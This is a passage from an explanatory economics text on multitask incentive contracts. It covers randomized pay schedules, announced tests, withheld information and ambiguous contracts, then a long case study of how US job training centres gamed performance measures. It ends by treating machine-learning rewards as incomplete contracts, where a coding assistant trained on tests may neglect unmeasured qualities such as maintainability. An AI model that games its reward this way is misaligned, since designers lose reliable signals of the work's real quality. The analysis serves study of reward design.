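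Contract A is meant for agents who find task 1 easier. They are willing to do 0.16 units of each task, which earns them 0.16 at a cost of 0.08, leaving 0.08. But agents who find task 2 easier gain more from contract A. They can do 0.6 units of task 2 and nothing else, which earns them 0.36 at a cost of 0.18, leaving 0.18. Each contract is therefore worth 0.10 more to the agents it isn't meant for than to those it is.

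Changing the fixed sums cannot solve this. The first kind of agent will avoid contract B only if A is worth at least 0.10 more to the first kind than B is to the second. The second kind will avoid A only if B is worth at least 0.10 more to the second kind than A is to the first. Both conditions cannot hold at once. The same argument applies to any other rates, because each contract is always worth more to the agent it was not meant for. With known linear rates, the principal can get balanced effort from one kind of agent while overpaying the other, or let both specialise.

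### A coin toss between two pay schedules

Ederer and colleagues' remedy is to announce two schedules and choose between them at random:

pay = fixed sum + βx₁ + kβx₂

pay = fixed sum + βx₂ + kβx₁

Here β is the rate on the favoured task, whereas earlier it was the fixed sum, and k is a number between −1 and 1 that sets the rate on the other task. The agent knows both schedules and the odds, but must choose efforts before learning how the coin has landed. An agent who does only the easier task will earn a lot if that task is favoured and little if it is not. Doing some of the harder task partly insures the agent against the second outcome.

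Let tₑ be effort on the easier task and tₕ effort on the harder one, so that T = tₑ + λtₕ. One more unit of effort on each task raises pay by β(1 + k) however the coin lands, and costs the agent T + λT. Setting these equal gives

**tₑ + λtₕ = β(1 + k) / (1 + λ)**

This determines how hard the agent works, and a second condition determines the balance. The agent earns β(1 − k)(tₑ − tₕ) more when the coin favours the easier task. A risk-averse agent values an extra dollar more after an unlucky toss than after a lucky one, and with the model's utility function the ratio is the exponential of r times the difference in pay. The agent shifts effort to the harder task until

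**exp[rβ(1 − k)(tₑ − tₕ)] = (λ − k) / (1 − kλ)**

If k is zero, the right-hand side is λ. The agent then accepts a gap at which an extra dollar is worth λ times as much after an unlucky toss as after a lucky one, because the insurance takes λ times as much effort.

Suppose λ = 1.5, β = 1, k = 0 and r = 2. The first equation gives tₑ + 1.5tₕ = 0.4, and the second gives tₑ − tₕ = ln(1.5)/2, or about 0.20. The agent therefore puts 0.28 units into the easier task and 0.08 into the harder one. If the principal instead paid a known rate of 0.4 on both tasks, the agent would put 0.40 into the easier task and nothing into the harder one.

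The table also shows the result for a more risk-averse agent. It assumes that the measures have no noise and that the smaller effort counts three times as much as the larger in the principal's benefit. The cost of effort is 0.08 in every row.

| Scheme | Easier task | Harder task | Benefit | Risk premium from the toss | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known equal rates | 0.40 | 0 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.020 |
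| Coin toss, r = 2 | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.130 | 0.010 | 0.039 |
| Coin toss, r = 10 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.154 | 0.002 | 0.072 |
| Perfect balance | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.160 | 0 | 0.080 |

Ederer and colleagues' formulas give a surplus of 0.033 for the best menu of known linear contracts, so the coin toss is better for both agents. Compensating the more risk-averse agent for the toss costs less, because that agent's efforts are nearly equal and the result hardly affects their pay.

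The principal can strengthen the incentive to balance by lowering k, even below zero, where results on the unfavoured task reduce pay. To get the same total effort, the principal must raise β, which exposes the agent to more of the noise in the measures. The next table shows the effect when r = 2. In the last column, the noise in each measure has a standard deviation of 0.1.

| k | β | Easier task | Harder task | Surplus, exact measures | Surplus, noisy measures |
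|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.039 | 0.029 |
| −0.3 | 1.43 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.068 | **0.046** |
| −0.6 | 2.50 | 0.17 | 0.15 | **0.077** | −0.008 |

The best menu of known contracts still yields about 0.033 with the noisy measures. A coin toss with k = 0 is now worse than that menu, one with k = −0.3 is better, and one with k = −0.6 loses money. Keeping the agent uncertain therefore helps only if the principal chooses the weights well.

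The coin toss is also less fragile than a known contract meant to balance effort across tasks. Under the coin toss, the agent's efforts change only gradually with λ, so a small error about the agent's preferences does little harm.

### When known rates are better

Ederer and colleagues proved that, in several situations, some contract whose terms the agent knows beats any coin toss of this kind. If the principal knows which task the agent finds harder, paying λ times as much for it balances effort perfectly without adding risk. If the agent finds both tasks equally hard, equal rates are enough. A known contract is also better if the smaller effort counts less than λ times as much as the larger, because specialising is then efficient.

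The toss also fails if the agent is not risk-averse enough. With k = 0, the agent does some of the harder task only if

r > (1 + λ) ln λ / β²

In the example, r must exceed 1.01. If the harder task were three times as burdensome as the easier one, instead of one and a half times, r would have to exceed 4.4. Below that level, the agent would do only the easier task, and the principal would have to compensate them for risk that served no purpose. The method works best when the agent only slightly prefers one task to the other and strongly dislikes risk, and when the measures contain little noise or are affected by the same noise.

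The principal should also avoid holding the toss too often. By the second equation, the agent will accept the same gap in effort for each toss, however much work the period contains. Twelve monthly tosses at the same rates would therefore allow twelve times the gap over a year that one annual toss would. They would also leave more of the year's pay to luck, because each toss puts the same amount of pay at stake.

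The coin toss gives people a reason to balance their effort because more work on a task raises the amount they will earn if the coin favours it. This reason disappears with target bonuses if effort only raises the chance of winning a fixed amount. Suppose a school will receive $10,000 if it meets its target in one subject, chosen at random from two. Better teaching in either subject raises the chance of winning if the coin selects that subject, but does not change the size of the prize. Ederer and colleagues note that random choice would therefore do nothing to balance effort in Glenn MacDonald and Leslie Marx's 2001 model, in which each task either succeeds or fails.

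### Publishing a rule that rewards balance

The comparison so far allows the principal to toss a coin but not to publish a nonlinear pay formula. Ederer and colleagues admit that this restriction is crucial. Without it, the principal could always replace the coin toss with a known contract that gives the agent the same incentives and costs less.

Suppose the coin decides which of two results earns $10 a point. An agent who scores 20 and 10 will receive either $200 or $100. If the agent's risk aversion, r, is 0.02 per dollar, this gamble is worth the same to them as a certain $128. If they score 15 on both, they will receive $150 either way. The principal could instead publish a formula that pays $128 for scores of 20 and 10, $150 for two scores of 15, and the equivalent certain amount for every other pair of scores. The agent would make the same choices, and the principal would save $22 on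 average whenever the scores were 20 and 10.

Ederer and colleagues reply that such a formula would be hard to describe and understand. They cite an experiment by Johannes Abeler and Simon Jäger in which people facing complex incentive schemes chose effort levels further from the ones that would have earned them the most. The objection to the exact formula is reasonable, but another variant in Ederer and colleagues' paper suggests a much simpler formula.

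In this variant, the principal chooses the schedule after seeing the results. The principal will choose the cheaper one, so an agent who expects this knows that pay will be β times the lower result plus kβ times the higher. Ederer and colleagues found that this arrangement does at least as well as the coin toss, because it gives the agent a stronger reason to balance effort between the tasks and imposes less risk. But the principal could simply publish the rule, which is easy to state when k = 0, since people are then paid for the worse of their two results.

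MacDonald and Marx found a related result for tasks that either succeed or fail: the more the principal needs both tasks, the more the best contract concentrates the reward on success in both. A principal who can measure both tasks and commit to a formula should therefore consider openly rewarding balance before keeping the agent uncertain.

The 2009 draft of Ederer and colleagues' paper suggests that random schemes may appeal mainly to principals who cannot commit to complicated formulas. Random schemes also have an advantage when measurement is expensive, because paying for the worse of two results requires measuring both. An auditor who can examine only one department a year can still give every department a reason to keep good accounts by not revealing in advance which one it will be. When Ederer and colleagues extended their analysis to jobs with many tasks, they found that the principal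 should reward fewer randomly chosen tasks when balance matters more, and more of them when averaging out noise matters more.

### Announcing the test

Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, also started from limited measurement but made a different argument about secrecy. He compared examining students with catching speeding drivers. If there are enough police, keeping their positions secret makes people drive slowly everywhere. If there are very few, drivers will risk speeding on every road, and the police may do better to announce where they will be so that people at least slow down there.

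Suppose an exam covers two of the ten topics in a course, and each tested topic that a student has learned is worth 10 to them. If the examiners do not announce the topics, each has a one-in-five chance of appearing, so learning it is worth 2 on average. A student who needs an average reward of at least 1 to learn a topic will learn all ten. A student who needs at least 5 will learn none. If the examiners announce the two topics, both students will learn only those two.

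Keeping the tested topics secret therefore leads the first student to learn eight more topics and the second to learn two fewer. Lazear concludes that examiners should tell people who find learning difficult exactly what the test requires. This advice may not hold if the reward is larger. If each tested topic were worth 30, an unannounced topic would be worth 6 on average, and both students would learn the whole course.

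This argument does not depend on risk aversion. The first student studies everything because the average reward makes each topic worth learning, whereas the agent facing a coin toss does the harder task to avoid a bad outcome. Lazear also assumes that the exam can cover only a few topics and that students have no private information about which topics they find easier.

The same reasoning can justify concentrating enforcement at certain times. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2005), in *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns*, showed that police who want to minimise crime may do best with random crackdowns, intermittent periods of unusually heavy surveillance. Patrols that would deter few people if spread evenly over the year may deter many if concentrated in a crackdown.

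### Withholding facts about the job

Even when the pay rule is public, a principal may know things about the work that affect the agent's effort. In *On Transparency in Organizations*, Jehiel (2015) asked when the principal should commit to withholding some of them. He found that revealing everything is almost never best if the principal's information has more dimensions than the agent's choice. In an example from his memo *Transparency in organization*, the principal knows how difficult the task is and how good the monitoring is, while the agent chooses only how hard to work.

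A simple example shows how withholding information from the agent can raise effort. Suppose the reward for a unit of effort is m, which is higher when monitoring is better, and the cost of effort t is ½ct², where c is higher when the task is harder. An agent who knows both m and c chooses t = m/c. On half the days the task is hard but well monitored, with c = 2 and m = 4, so effort is 2. On the other days it is easy but poorly monitored, with c = 1 and m = 0.5, so effort is 0.5. Average effort is 1.25.

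If the agent cannot tell the days apart, the best single level of effort is (4 + 0.5)/(2 + 1), or 1.5. Silence raises average effort because the hard days, when an informed agent would work more, have more influence on the choice. If the hard days were instead the poorly monitored ones, with m = 1, and the easy days had m = 2, silence would reduce average effort from 1.25 to 1.

This also helps explain why full disclosure is rarely best. If a hard task and an easy task would lead to the same effort, a slightly different pair usually exists in which the hard task gets a little more effort. The principal can gain by hiding the difference between those two tasks and revealing everything else. In the first case above, though, the agent's average reward less the cost of effort falls from 2.06 to 1.69, because they work too little on some days and too much on others. People who can choose their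 employer may want compensation for that loss.

### Leaving the terms ambiguous

The coin toss has known odds, but many contracts are so vague that people don't know the odds. A university may promise promotion for "research productivity and excellence" without saying what that means. *Ambiguous Contracts* (Dütting, Feldman and colleagues, 2023) studies principals who are deliberately vague. The agent in the paper does not mind ordinary risk but is ambiguity-averse, so it judges each action by the least it could earn under any of the possible pay schedules.

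In one of their examples, we can think of the agent as a salesperson with two products. An agent who works on one product sells it half the time, at a cost of ¼. An agent who works on both always makes exactly one sale, which is equally likely to be of either product, at a cost of ¾. Every sale is worth 2 to the firm.

The best ordinary contract pays 1 for any sale. The salesperson works on both products and gains ¼ on average after the cost of effort, and the firm keeps 1. Under the ambiguous contract, the firm pays 1.5 for a sale of one product and nothing for a sale of the other, without saying which is which. Working on only one product looks worthless, since it could be the one that pays nothing. Working on both earns ¾ on average whichever product is rewarded, which just covers the cost of effort, and the firm keeps 1.25.

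The firm's extra ¼ comes entirely from the salesperson, who does the same work as before for less pay. But in another of Dütting and colleagues' examples, ambiguity leads the agent to take a more productive action, which raises the principal's payoff from 3 to 4 and the agent's from 0 to 0.2.

For the threat to be credible, the principal must expect to pay the same under every schedule once the agent does what the principal wants. Otherwise the agent would expect the principal to choose the cheaper one. This holds in the sales example, where both schedules cost the firm ¾ on average.

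The salesperson can defeat the scheme by tossing a coin to decide which product to work on. Whichever product earns the bonus, they then sell it a quarter of the time, so their pay averages 0.375. After the cost of effort they gain 0.125, which is more than they would gain by working on both products. The firm's profit drops to 0.625, well below what the ordinary contract would earn. Dütting and colleagues proved that the principal can never gain from ambiguity if the agent can randomise in this way. Randomising does not help the agent in Ederer and colleagues' model, because that agent already knows the odds and a second coin toss does not remove any risk.

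The principal also gains nothing from ambiguity if, of any two possible schedules, one always pays at least as much as the other. A salesperson who does not know whether the commission is 5% or 8% can assume it is 5%. But in Ederer and colleagues' coin toss, each schedule pays more for a different task, so the agent cannot treat either as the worse.

The salesperson's contract needed only two schedules, but in general the best ambiguous contract may need almost as many schedules as the agent has possible actions. Dütting, Feldman and Rashti (2025), in *Succinct Ambiguous Contracts*, found that leaving out one of them can halve the principal's payoff. It is hard to imagine an employer telling an employee that any of a dozen contradictory pay schedules might apply, so employers probably can't achieve the largest theoretical gains.

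### Fairness, trust and learning what is wanted

In the coin-toss example with r = 2, someone who puts 0.28 units into one task and 0.08 into the other earns a bonus of either 0.28 or 0.08 on top of the fixed sum. If the employer tosses a separate coin for each person, two people who do identical work can receive very different bonuses. A single toss for everyone avoids this, but it favours those who prefer the rewarded task. The unfairness shrinks as effort becomes more balanced, but the employer cannot eliminate it, because people balance their effort out of fear of an unlucky toss.

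People may also suspect that the toss was rigged, because once the results are in, the employer can save money by claiming that the coin favoured the task on which someone did worse. The employer can avoid this suspicion by tossing the coin in public after the work is finished. If the toss happens earlier, anyone who learns the result has a strong incentive to neglect the other task. The employer need not hide the schedules or the odds in either case.

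Vague criteria are harder to defend. Dütting and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguous contracts can burden agents, because the contracts are hard to evaluate and enforce and because principals can use them to extract more from agents. Vagueness can also favour insiders. A junior lecturer who knows members of the promotion committee may have a good idea of what "excellence" means, while an equally able colleague has to guess.

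People also use published weights to judge what the principal values. A new teacher who sees that only test scores count toward pay may conclude that the rest of the job doesn't matter. But if the school keeps the weights secret, the teacher may waste effort on work that nobody wants. A school that uses a coin toss can avoid both problems by explaining that the two tasks matter equally and that chance will decide which one affects pay.

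Random rewards make it harder for teachers to judge their work from their pay, because a small bonus can reflect either poor work or bad luck. If the school measures both tasks, it should tell teachers both results and the outcome of the coin toss. If it measures only the task the coin selects, teachers will learn nothing about how well they did the other one.

A school could run a trial to test whether the benefits of uncertainty outweigh these drawbacks. It could pay some teachers at known equal rates for the two tasks, some at rates set by a coin toss, and some for the worse of their two results, while measuring both tasks for everyone. If the last two groups balanced their effort equally well, the school could drop the coin toss and announce that it will pay for the worse result.

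## Checking a measure once it is in use: US job training programmes

A trial before launch shows how people respond in the first weeks or months, but they may take years to learn all the ways to exploit a measure. The principal therefore has to keep checking the measure after launch, which is hard when nobody can observe the true benefit. The federal job training programme in the United States is unusual because researchers estimated its true benefit in a large randomised experiment while local agencies were earning rewards based on different measures.

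The Job Training Partnership Act of 1982 (JTPA) funded classroom courses, subsidised work placements and help with job searches, mainly for poor people. More than 620 local training centres ran the programme and had wide discretion over whom to admit and what to teach. The federal government steered the centres with performance measures and budget awards instead of rigid rules, as Courty and Marschke (2003) explain in *Making Government Accountable*.

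The training was meant to raise people's earnings. The Department of Labor could not observe what trainees would have earned without it, so it rewarded centres for how many people had jobs when they left the programme, and at what wage. In a sample of 6,500 adults, between a quarter and a third already had a job when they started training. Many still had the same job at the end, and the centre could count each of these as a success.

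The awards were large enough to matter. *The JTPA Incentive System* (Courty and Marschke, 2011) reports that the average award in 1987 was about $120,000, or 7% of a centre's training budget, and that the largest came to nearly 60%. Centres could spend part of the money on staff bonuses but rarely did. They still wanted it because it paid for more training, enhanced managers' reputations and gave local mayors something to boast about. To qualify, a centre usually had to meet numerical standards, which the department adjusted for local conditions. Some states paid the whole award for just meeting the standards, so centres there had no financial reason to exceed them.

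### An experiment that estimated the true benefit

In the late 1980s, 16 centres in the National JTPA Study randomly assigned the applicants they had accepted either to a group that could enrol or to a control group that could not enrol for 18 months. The two groups were alike at the start, so the difference in their later earnings is an estimate of what the programme added. Researchers surveyed people after about 18 months, and surveyed a random subsample again after about 30 months.

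In the standard model's terms, the study provided data on the benefit B as well as the performance measures, so researchers could check whether the actions that raised a centre's score also raised its trainees' earnings. But an experiment like this cannot serve as the performance measure itself, because it took seven years and, by one estimate, cost more than $21 million.

The organisers tried to choose centres at random, but too many refused, so the study used 16 that volunteered. Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2011) note in *Do Short-Run Performance Measures Predict Long-Run Impacts?* that these centres looked much like the rest on average, and they treat the results as suggestive for the programme as a whole.

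### Choosing the day on which to count people

A trainee affected a centre's score only when the centre officially closed the case. Under an earlier programme, centres had kept some people on their books for two or three years after last seeing them, apparently to avoid recording failures. The department therefore required centres under the 1982 act to close a case within 90 days of the person's last training or other service. It didn't require them to close cases immediately because staff might need time to help people find work.

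Courty and Marschke (2004), in *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, examined how centres used the 90 days. A centre seeking the highest employment rate would close a case immediately if the person had a job when training ended. Otherwise it would close the case on the day the person started a job, or on day 90 if they had not found one. On average, centres did this. Heckman, Heinrich and colleagues (2011) report in *The Performance of Performance Standards* that the practice raised the recorded employment rate from 47.0% to 58.3%.

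The additional 11.3 percentage points represent people who did find jobs, but a centre could count someone on the first day of a job that lasted a week. About a quarter of those who had a job when their case closed were no longer in that job three months later.

The end of the financial year offered a second opportunity. By then a centre would have some people who had finished training, had no job and were still within their 90 days. It could close their cases now or leave them for next year's figures. If N is the number of cases already closed this year, Nₑ the number of those people who had jobs, and S the required employment rate, the centre could close

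**Nₑ/S − N**

more cases of unemployed people before its rate fell below the standard. Suppose a centre has closed 200 cases, has 30 unemployed people waiting and faces a standard of 60%. The table gives its best choice on the last day of the year.

| People with jobs among the 200 | Employment rate so far | Unemployed cases to close now | Final employment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 70% | 30 | 61% |
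| 126 | 63% | 10 | 60% |
| 115 | 57.5% | 30 | 50% |

The first centre can record all its failures and still earn its award. The third has already missed its award, so it also records them all, leaving none to count against it next year. Only the second has a reason to delay recording most of its failures. Courty and Marschke found that centres closed unemployed people's cases sooner at the end of the year if they were either well above or well below the standard. It is hard to see how this timing would help the trainees.

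Courty and Marschke found that timing cases harmed the training as well as affecting the records. The programme raised earnings least at the centres that timed their cases most actively. Centres were also more likely to cut training short in June, the last month of the financial year, and people in training in June gained less from it. If timing had affected only the records, it need not have done much harm. Had every centre gained 11 points, for example, the department could have raised the standard by 11 points and left the awards unchanged.

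The comparison between centres is weaker evidence, because a badly run centre might both manipulate its figures and train people poorly. The June results are more convincing because they coincide with a deadline that had nothing to do with the trainees. They fit Courty and Marschke's explanation that staff diverted time from training to managing their figures.

### Whether high scores went with large gains

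Even without any manipulation, a person's earnings after training are the sum of two parts:

earnings after training = earnings without training + gain from training

If earnings without training vary much more than the gains from training, earnings after training will be a poor measure of the gain. Suppose that earnings without training have a standard deviation of $6,000, that gains have a standard deviation of $1,000, and that the two are unrelated. The correlation between earnings after training and the gain is then only 1,000/√(6,000² + 1,000²), or about 0.16. In practice, the correlation could even be negative, because someone who goes on to further study after the programme may earn little at first and much more later.

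Heckman, Heinrich and Smith tested how well the programme's measures predicted gains. An experiment can estimate the average gain for a type of person, but not one person's gain, because nobody is in both the treatment and control groups. They divided the adults into 43 overlapping subgroups by characteristics such as education, race, time since last job and training centre. For each subgroup, they estimated the gain from the experiment and calculated the average score on each measure. They then estimated how the gain varied with each score across the subgroups.

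The table gives their results for total earnings over 18 and 30 months, with standard errors in brackets. The follow-up measures record people's situation 13 weeks after they left the programme.

| Difference in the measure | Women, 18 months | Women, 30 months | Men, 18 months | Men, 30 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly wage on leaving, $1 higher | −$578 (304) | −$1,730 (1,281) | $465 (395) | −$1,406 (1,653) |
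| Employment rate on leaving, 10 points higher | −$12 (94) | −$207 (393) | $254 (138) | $367 (587) |
| Weekly earnings at follow-up, $10 higher | −$37 (88) | −$121 (365) | $67 (74) | −$208 (318) |
| Employment rate at follow-up, 10 points higher | $151 (148) | −$187 (624) | $258 (249) | $1,872 (984) |

For women, most of the estimates are negative, meaning that subgroups with better scores gained less from the programme. For men, the estimates for employment rates are positive, meaning that subgroups with higher employment rates gained more. None of the measures explained more than about 8% of the variation in earnings gains between subgroups. Measuring people 13 weeks later usually made the prediction worse.

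Heckman and colleagues conclude that the correlation between the measures and long-run gains was essentially zero. This is reasonable as a judgement on whether the department could rely on the measures, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a useful relationship in every case. The last figure for men, for instance, is large and nearly significant. Of the 32 relationships the study reports, including similar estimates for gains in employment, seven are significant at the 10% level, four of them negative and three positive. Chance alone would produce about three significant results. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the measures were poor guides to long-run gains than that they were negatively related to those gains.

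Heckman and colleagues reviewed six earlier studies, of which four reached similar conclusions and two had mixed results. The most favourable results came from a study of a scheme that trained welfare recipients as home health aides, where the employment and earnings measures did predict earnings gains. Everyone in the scheme received much the same training for the same job, so differences in score were less likely to reflect differences in the kind of help people had received.

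These comparisons can also miss harm that the reward has already done. Heckman and colleagues give an example with two types of trainee. Type A would gain 100 from a classroom course and 40 from help with a job search. Type B would gain 30 from the course and 40 from the help. The help adds 40 to the centre's score for either type, while the course adds 20 for type A and 10 for type B. Staff who cared only about gains would send type A to the course and give type B help with a job search, for a total gain of 140. Staff who cared only about the score would give both types help with a job search, for a total gain of 80. A researcher would later find that both types had gained 40 and scored 40, and would see no sign of the loss.

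The analysis also cannot show whether the awards made staff work harder. If extra effort had raised every participant's earnings by $100, the relationship between scores and gains would have been the same.

### Choosing applicants who would score well

The usual complaint about the programme was cream skimming, or admitting applicants who were likely to score well whether or not the training would help them. At one Illinois agency, an intake worker described enrolling a man who had been laid off from a highly paid, skilled job and hoped to be called back to it. The intake worker expected an easy success and assigned him to job search assistance.

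Cream skimming wastes money if the people who score well gain less than those they displace, but makes the programme more efficient if they gain more. Heckman and colleagues estimated the effect in two ways.

In the first, they assumed that training does not change people's rank in earnings. Someone with median earnings among those offered training, for example, would also have had median earnings in the control group, so the difference between the two medians is that person's gain. For women, the estimated gain was zero for the lowest fifth, who had no earnings in either group, about $800 over 18 months for nearly everyone between the lowest fifth and the top tenth, and higher at the very top. The pattern for men was less regular but also fairly flat. Choosing the more employable applicants would therefore have made little difference to the total gain, unless the alternative was to concentrate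 on people with almost no prospect of work.

The assumption about rank is strong. Training could get some people into work who would otherwise have earned nothing, and keep the same number of others out of work. The two groups would then have equal numbers of people without earnings, and the method would record no gain or loss for any of the people affected.

The second method avoids this assumption by comparing the average gains of different types of applicant. Its results for men and women conflict. Over 18 months, men who already had a job gained $2,839, unemployed men gained $719, and men who were not looking for work lost $2,194. This suggests that choosing men with better prospects was efficient. But over 30 months, women on welfare gained $3,624 while other women lost $947, which suggests the opposite for women. Most of the other differences between types were too uncertain to interpret.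 Heckman and colleagues doubt that caseworkers knew any better who would benefit, since they rarely learned how people fared in the long run.

Michael Cragg's 1997 study is less favourable. Cragg took account of the different incentive rules that states had adopted, whereas most earlier researchers had relied on the federal guidelines. As Heckman and colleagues summarise it, people who had worked more of the time since leaving school had smaller earnings increases after the programme. A centre that preferred applicants with a good work history would then give places to those who gained least. However, Cragg measured gains by comparing earnings before and after the programme, without a randomised control group. People often enter training just after their earnings have dropped, and many of them would have seen their earnings recover anyway. The experiment is better evidence on gains, although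 it covers only 16 centres.

It is also easy to blame caseworkers for differences in participation that they did not cause. In *Do the Determinants of Program Participation Data Provide Evidence of Cream Skimming?*, Heckman and Smith (2011) followed people through each stage from eligibility to enrolment. Much of the difference between groups arose before staff made any decision, from the eligibility rules and from who had heard of the programme. But they found some signs of cream skimming at the final stage, where staff had the most control.

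In *Lessons for Advancing Future Performance Standards Systems* (2011), Heckman, Heinrich and Smith conclude that fears of cream skimming are overstated. That conclusion is reasonable with regard to efficiency, but it does not settle whether the selection was fair, because two applicants may gain equally from a training place while one needs it much more.

### Comparing the correlation before and after

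The studies described so far looked for particular kinds of gaming. Courty and Marschke proposed a before-and-after test that a principal can use without knowing what form the gaming takes. If a measure's correlation with the true goal falls once people are paid according to it, the fall indicates that the measure is distorted.

To illustrate the test with invented numbers, suppose the quality of training varies between centres with a standard deviation of 3 units. Each unit adds one percentage point to a centre's employment rate and $100 to its trainees' average gain. Local job markets add noise to the employment rate, with a variance of 7. With gains measured in hundreds of dollars, the variance of the gain is 9, the variance of the employment rate is 9 + 7 = 16, and their covariance is 9. The correlation is 9/(3 × 4), or 0.75.

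The department now starts to reward the employment rate, and centres inflate it by amounts that have a variance of 9 and are unrelated to the quality of their training. If the inflation takes no staff away from training, the variance of the employment rate rises to 25 and the correlation drops to 9/(3 × 5), or 0.60. If each point of inflation takes staff away from training and reduces the average gain by a third of a unit, the correlation drops to 0.38. The table compares these cases with three others.

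| What changes after the reward | Covariance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 | 0.75 |
| Centres inflate the rate by different amounts, at no cost to training | 9 | 0.60 |
| Centres inflate the rate by different amounts, and training suffers | 6 | 0.38 |
| Every centre inflates the rate by the same amount | 9 | 0.75 |
| No gaming, but the variance of the noise rises from 7 to 16 | 9 | 0.60 |
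| No gaming, but weaker centres catch up, so quality varies by 2 units instead of 3 | 4 | 0.60 |

The covariance helps to distinguish the second row from the third. According to Sloof and van Praag, a fall in the covariance indicates gaming specifically, provided the reward has not weakened incentives overall. If only the correlation falls, agents may just be doing useful things in the wrong proportions.

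The remaining rows show how the test can go wrong. It misses gaming if every centre games the measure by the same amount. It can also give a false alarm if a recession hits some towns harder than others, or if the reward improves weak centres so much that the differences between centres shrink. The last case is the most awkward because the covariance falls too.

The correlation between a measure and the goal can also fall because of how the principal chose the measure. If an organisation adopts a measure because it has recently tracked the goal unusually well, part of that record was probably luck, and the correlation will tend to drop afterwards whatever anyone does. Sloof and van Praag dealt with this by comparing American companies that began paying top managers for Economic Value Added, which is profit after tax less a charge for the capital used, with similar companies that did not.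 They found that the measure was distorted and that managers gamed it. They add that it may still be better than the alternatives, since any practical measure is likely to fail the test to some degree.

Courty and Marschke applied the test to the training programme, looking at the point when the department began to reward employment measured 13 weeks after people left. They found some evidence of distortion, which Sloof and van Praag describe as weak support. The test takes less work than looking for every possible form of gaming, but it requires an estimate of the true benefit both before and after the reward begins, so a principal who hopes to use it should start collecting that information before launch.

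A check on timing needs much less. The department's records included the dates when each person's training ended and when the centre closed the case. The department could have recalculated every centre's employment rate from the training end date, which was harder for centres to manipulate, and investigated the centres whose rates changed most.

### Two decades of revisions

The department changed its measures several times. Courty and Marschke describe a cycle in which officials introduced a measure, local managers learned how to exploit it, and officials found out and revised it. Managers had the advantage because they worked with the rules every day.

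The 90-day limit was one such revision, and the follow-up measures, which the department phased in from 1988, were another. Officials hoped counting people 13 weeks after they left would encourage training with lasting effects. Courty and Marschke later interviewed managers at some of the centres in the experiment. Nine of the eleven who answered the relevant question said staff now kept track of people until the follow-up date. One centre telephoned them in weeks 2, 6, 10 and 13. Some centres offered childcare, transport or clothing allowances, or pressed employers to keep people on. All the managers said they offered no further help after week 13.

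Some of this help may have done lasting good, because a person who keeps a job for three months may be more likely to keep it for a year. But much of it was aimed at having people in work on the date when employment was measured, so the revision had partly delayed the old problem by three months.

Another revision may have removed a useful measure. In the early years, the department also judged centres by their spending for each person who found a job. Officials came to believe that this discouraged longer courses, and they dropped it. Gerald Marschke found that centres then offered more vocational classes, as intended, but that the programme's effect on earnings fell, because these classes produced the smallest gains of the main kinds of training. Heckman and colleagues note that the cost measure might also have led centres to lower the quality of each course to save money, so dropping it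 may not have been a mistake. Lobbying against the measure by organisations that sold classroom training may also have influenced the decision.

Officials also tried to make the standards fairer by adjusting them for each centre's circumstances. They used a statistical method called regression to estimate how much each local factor had affected past results. In 1987, a centre's required employment rate was about 0.6 percentage points lower for each additional percentage point of local unemployment, and 0.276 points lower for each additional percentage point of its participants who received welfare.

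The second adjustment changed which applicants were attractive to centres. Suppose a centre with 100 participants replaces one who is not on welfare with one who is. Its standard falls by 0.276 points, and its expected employment rate falls by one hundredth of the difference between the two people's chances of having a job. The centre therefore gains if the welfare recipient's chance is less than 27.6 percentage points below the other person's. This gives it a reason to admit more welfare recipients, but also to pick the most employable among them, because the adjustment is the same for all.

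Courty and Marschke suggest that centres may have chosen applicants partly to lower the standards they had to meet, but do not test this. They also report that in 1988, nine of the 16 states in their sample used a more direct incentive, paying centres for enrolling people from groups that had trouble finding work, such as high school dropouts and older workers.

The Workforce Investment Act of 1998 replaced the 1982 act. It moved the follow-up to six months, added surveys of participants and employers, and introduced a measure of the change in earnings between before and after the programme. This last measure credits centres with the recovery that many people would have made without training, although it sounds closer to the true goal. In 2002 government auditors reported that centres might still be choosing whom to serve based on the need to meet targets. Heckman and colleagues saw no reason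 to think the new measures predicted long-run gains any better than the old ones.

Congress replaced that law with the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act of 2014. Under the new law, officials count how many participants have jobs in the second and fourth quarters after they leave, and record their median earnings in the second. The law also requires a statistical model to adjust states' targets for economic conditions and participants' characteristics. The later dates make short-lived fixes less useful for meeting targets. But the measures still track levels of employment and earnings rather than gains, and the model can correct only for the characteristics it includes.

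Courty and Marschke proposed a different remedy for timing. The department could check whether people had jobs on an unannounced, randomly chosen day within a fixed period. If payroll records cover the whole period, the department could instead reward the total time each person spent in work. That would give centres the same reason to care about every day, without making their awards depend on which day was chosen.

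## Writing a machine-learning reward as a multitask contract

Like the Department of Labor, designers of machine-learning systems often have to reward what they can count instead of what they value. This happens in reinforcement learning, a training method that makes a system more likely to repeat behaviour that earned a high numerical reward. The reward may come from an automatic test or from a reward model, a second system that predicts which answers people would prefer. Suppose a designer rewards a coding assistant when its programs pass a set of tests. The designer also wants programs that other people can read and maintain, but the tests do not check for this.

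The multitask model fits this case closely:

| Multitask model | Machine learning |
|---|---|
| Principal | The designer |
| Agent | The trained system |
| Performance measure | The score from a test, grader or reward model |
| Incentive strength | The weight on each scored quality, and how hard training pushes for a higher score |
| Unmeasured tasks | Valuable qualities that do not affect the score |
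| Limited effort | Limited computation |

The fixed sum has no counterpart, because the designer need not persuade the system to take the job.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argued that a reward function is like an incomplete contract. Contracts are incomplete because the parties cannot foresee everything, drafting is expensive, and courts cannot verify some outcomes. Reward designers have similar limits, since nobody yet knows how to train a system to recognise certain qualities. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore called errors in rewards "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", and thought designers should look for the best imperfect reward, as economists look for the best incomplete contract.

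Holmstrom and Milgrom's model can be applied to a self-driving car. A designer can reward the car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but it is hard to reward it for making room for other drivers. The designer may therefore need to reward quick arrival at less than its full value, or leave out a reward for something that is easy to measure.

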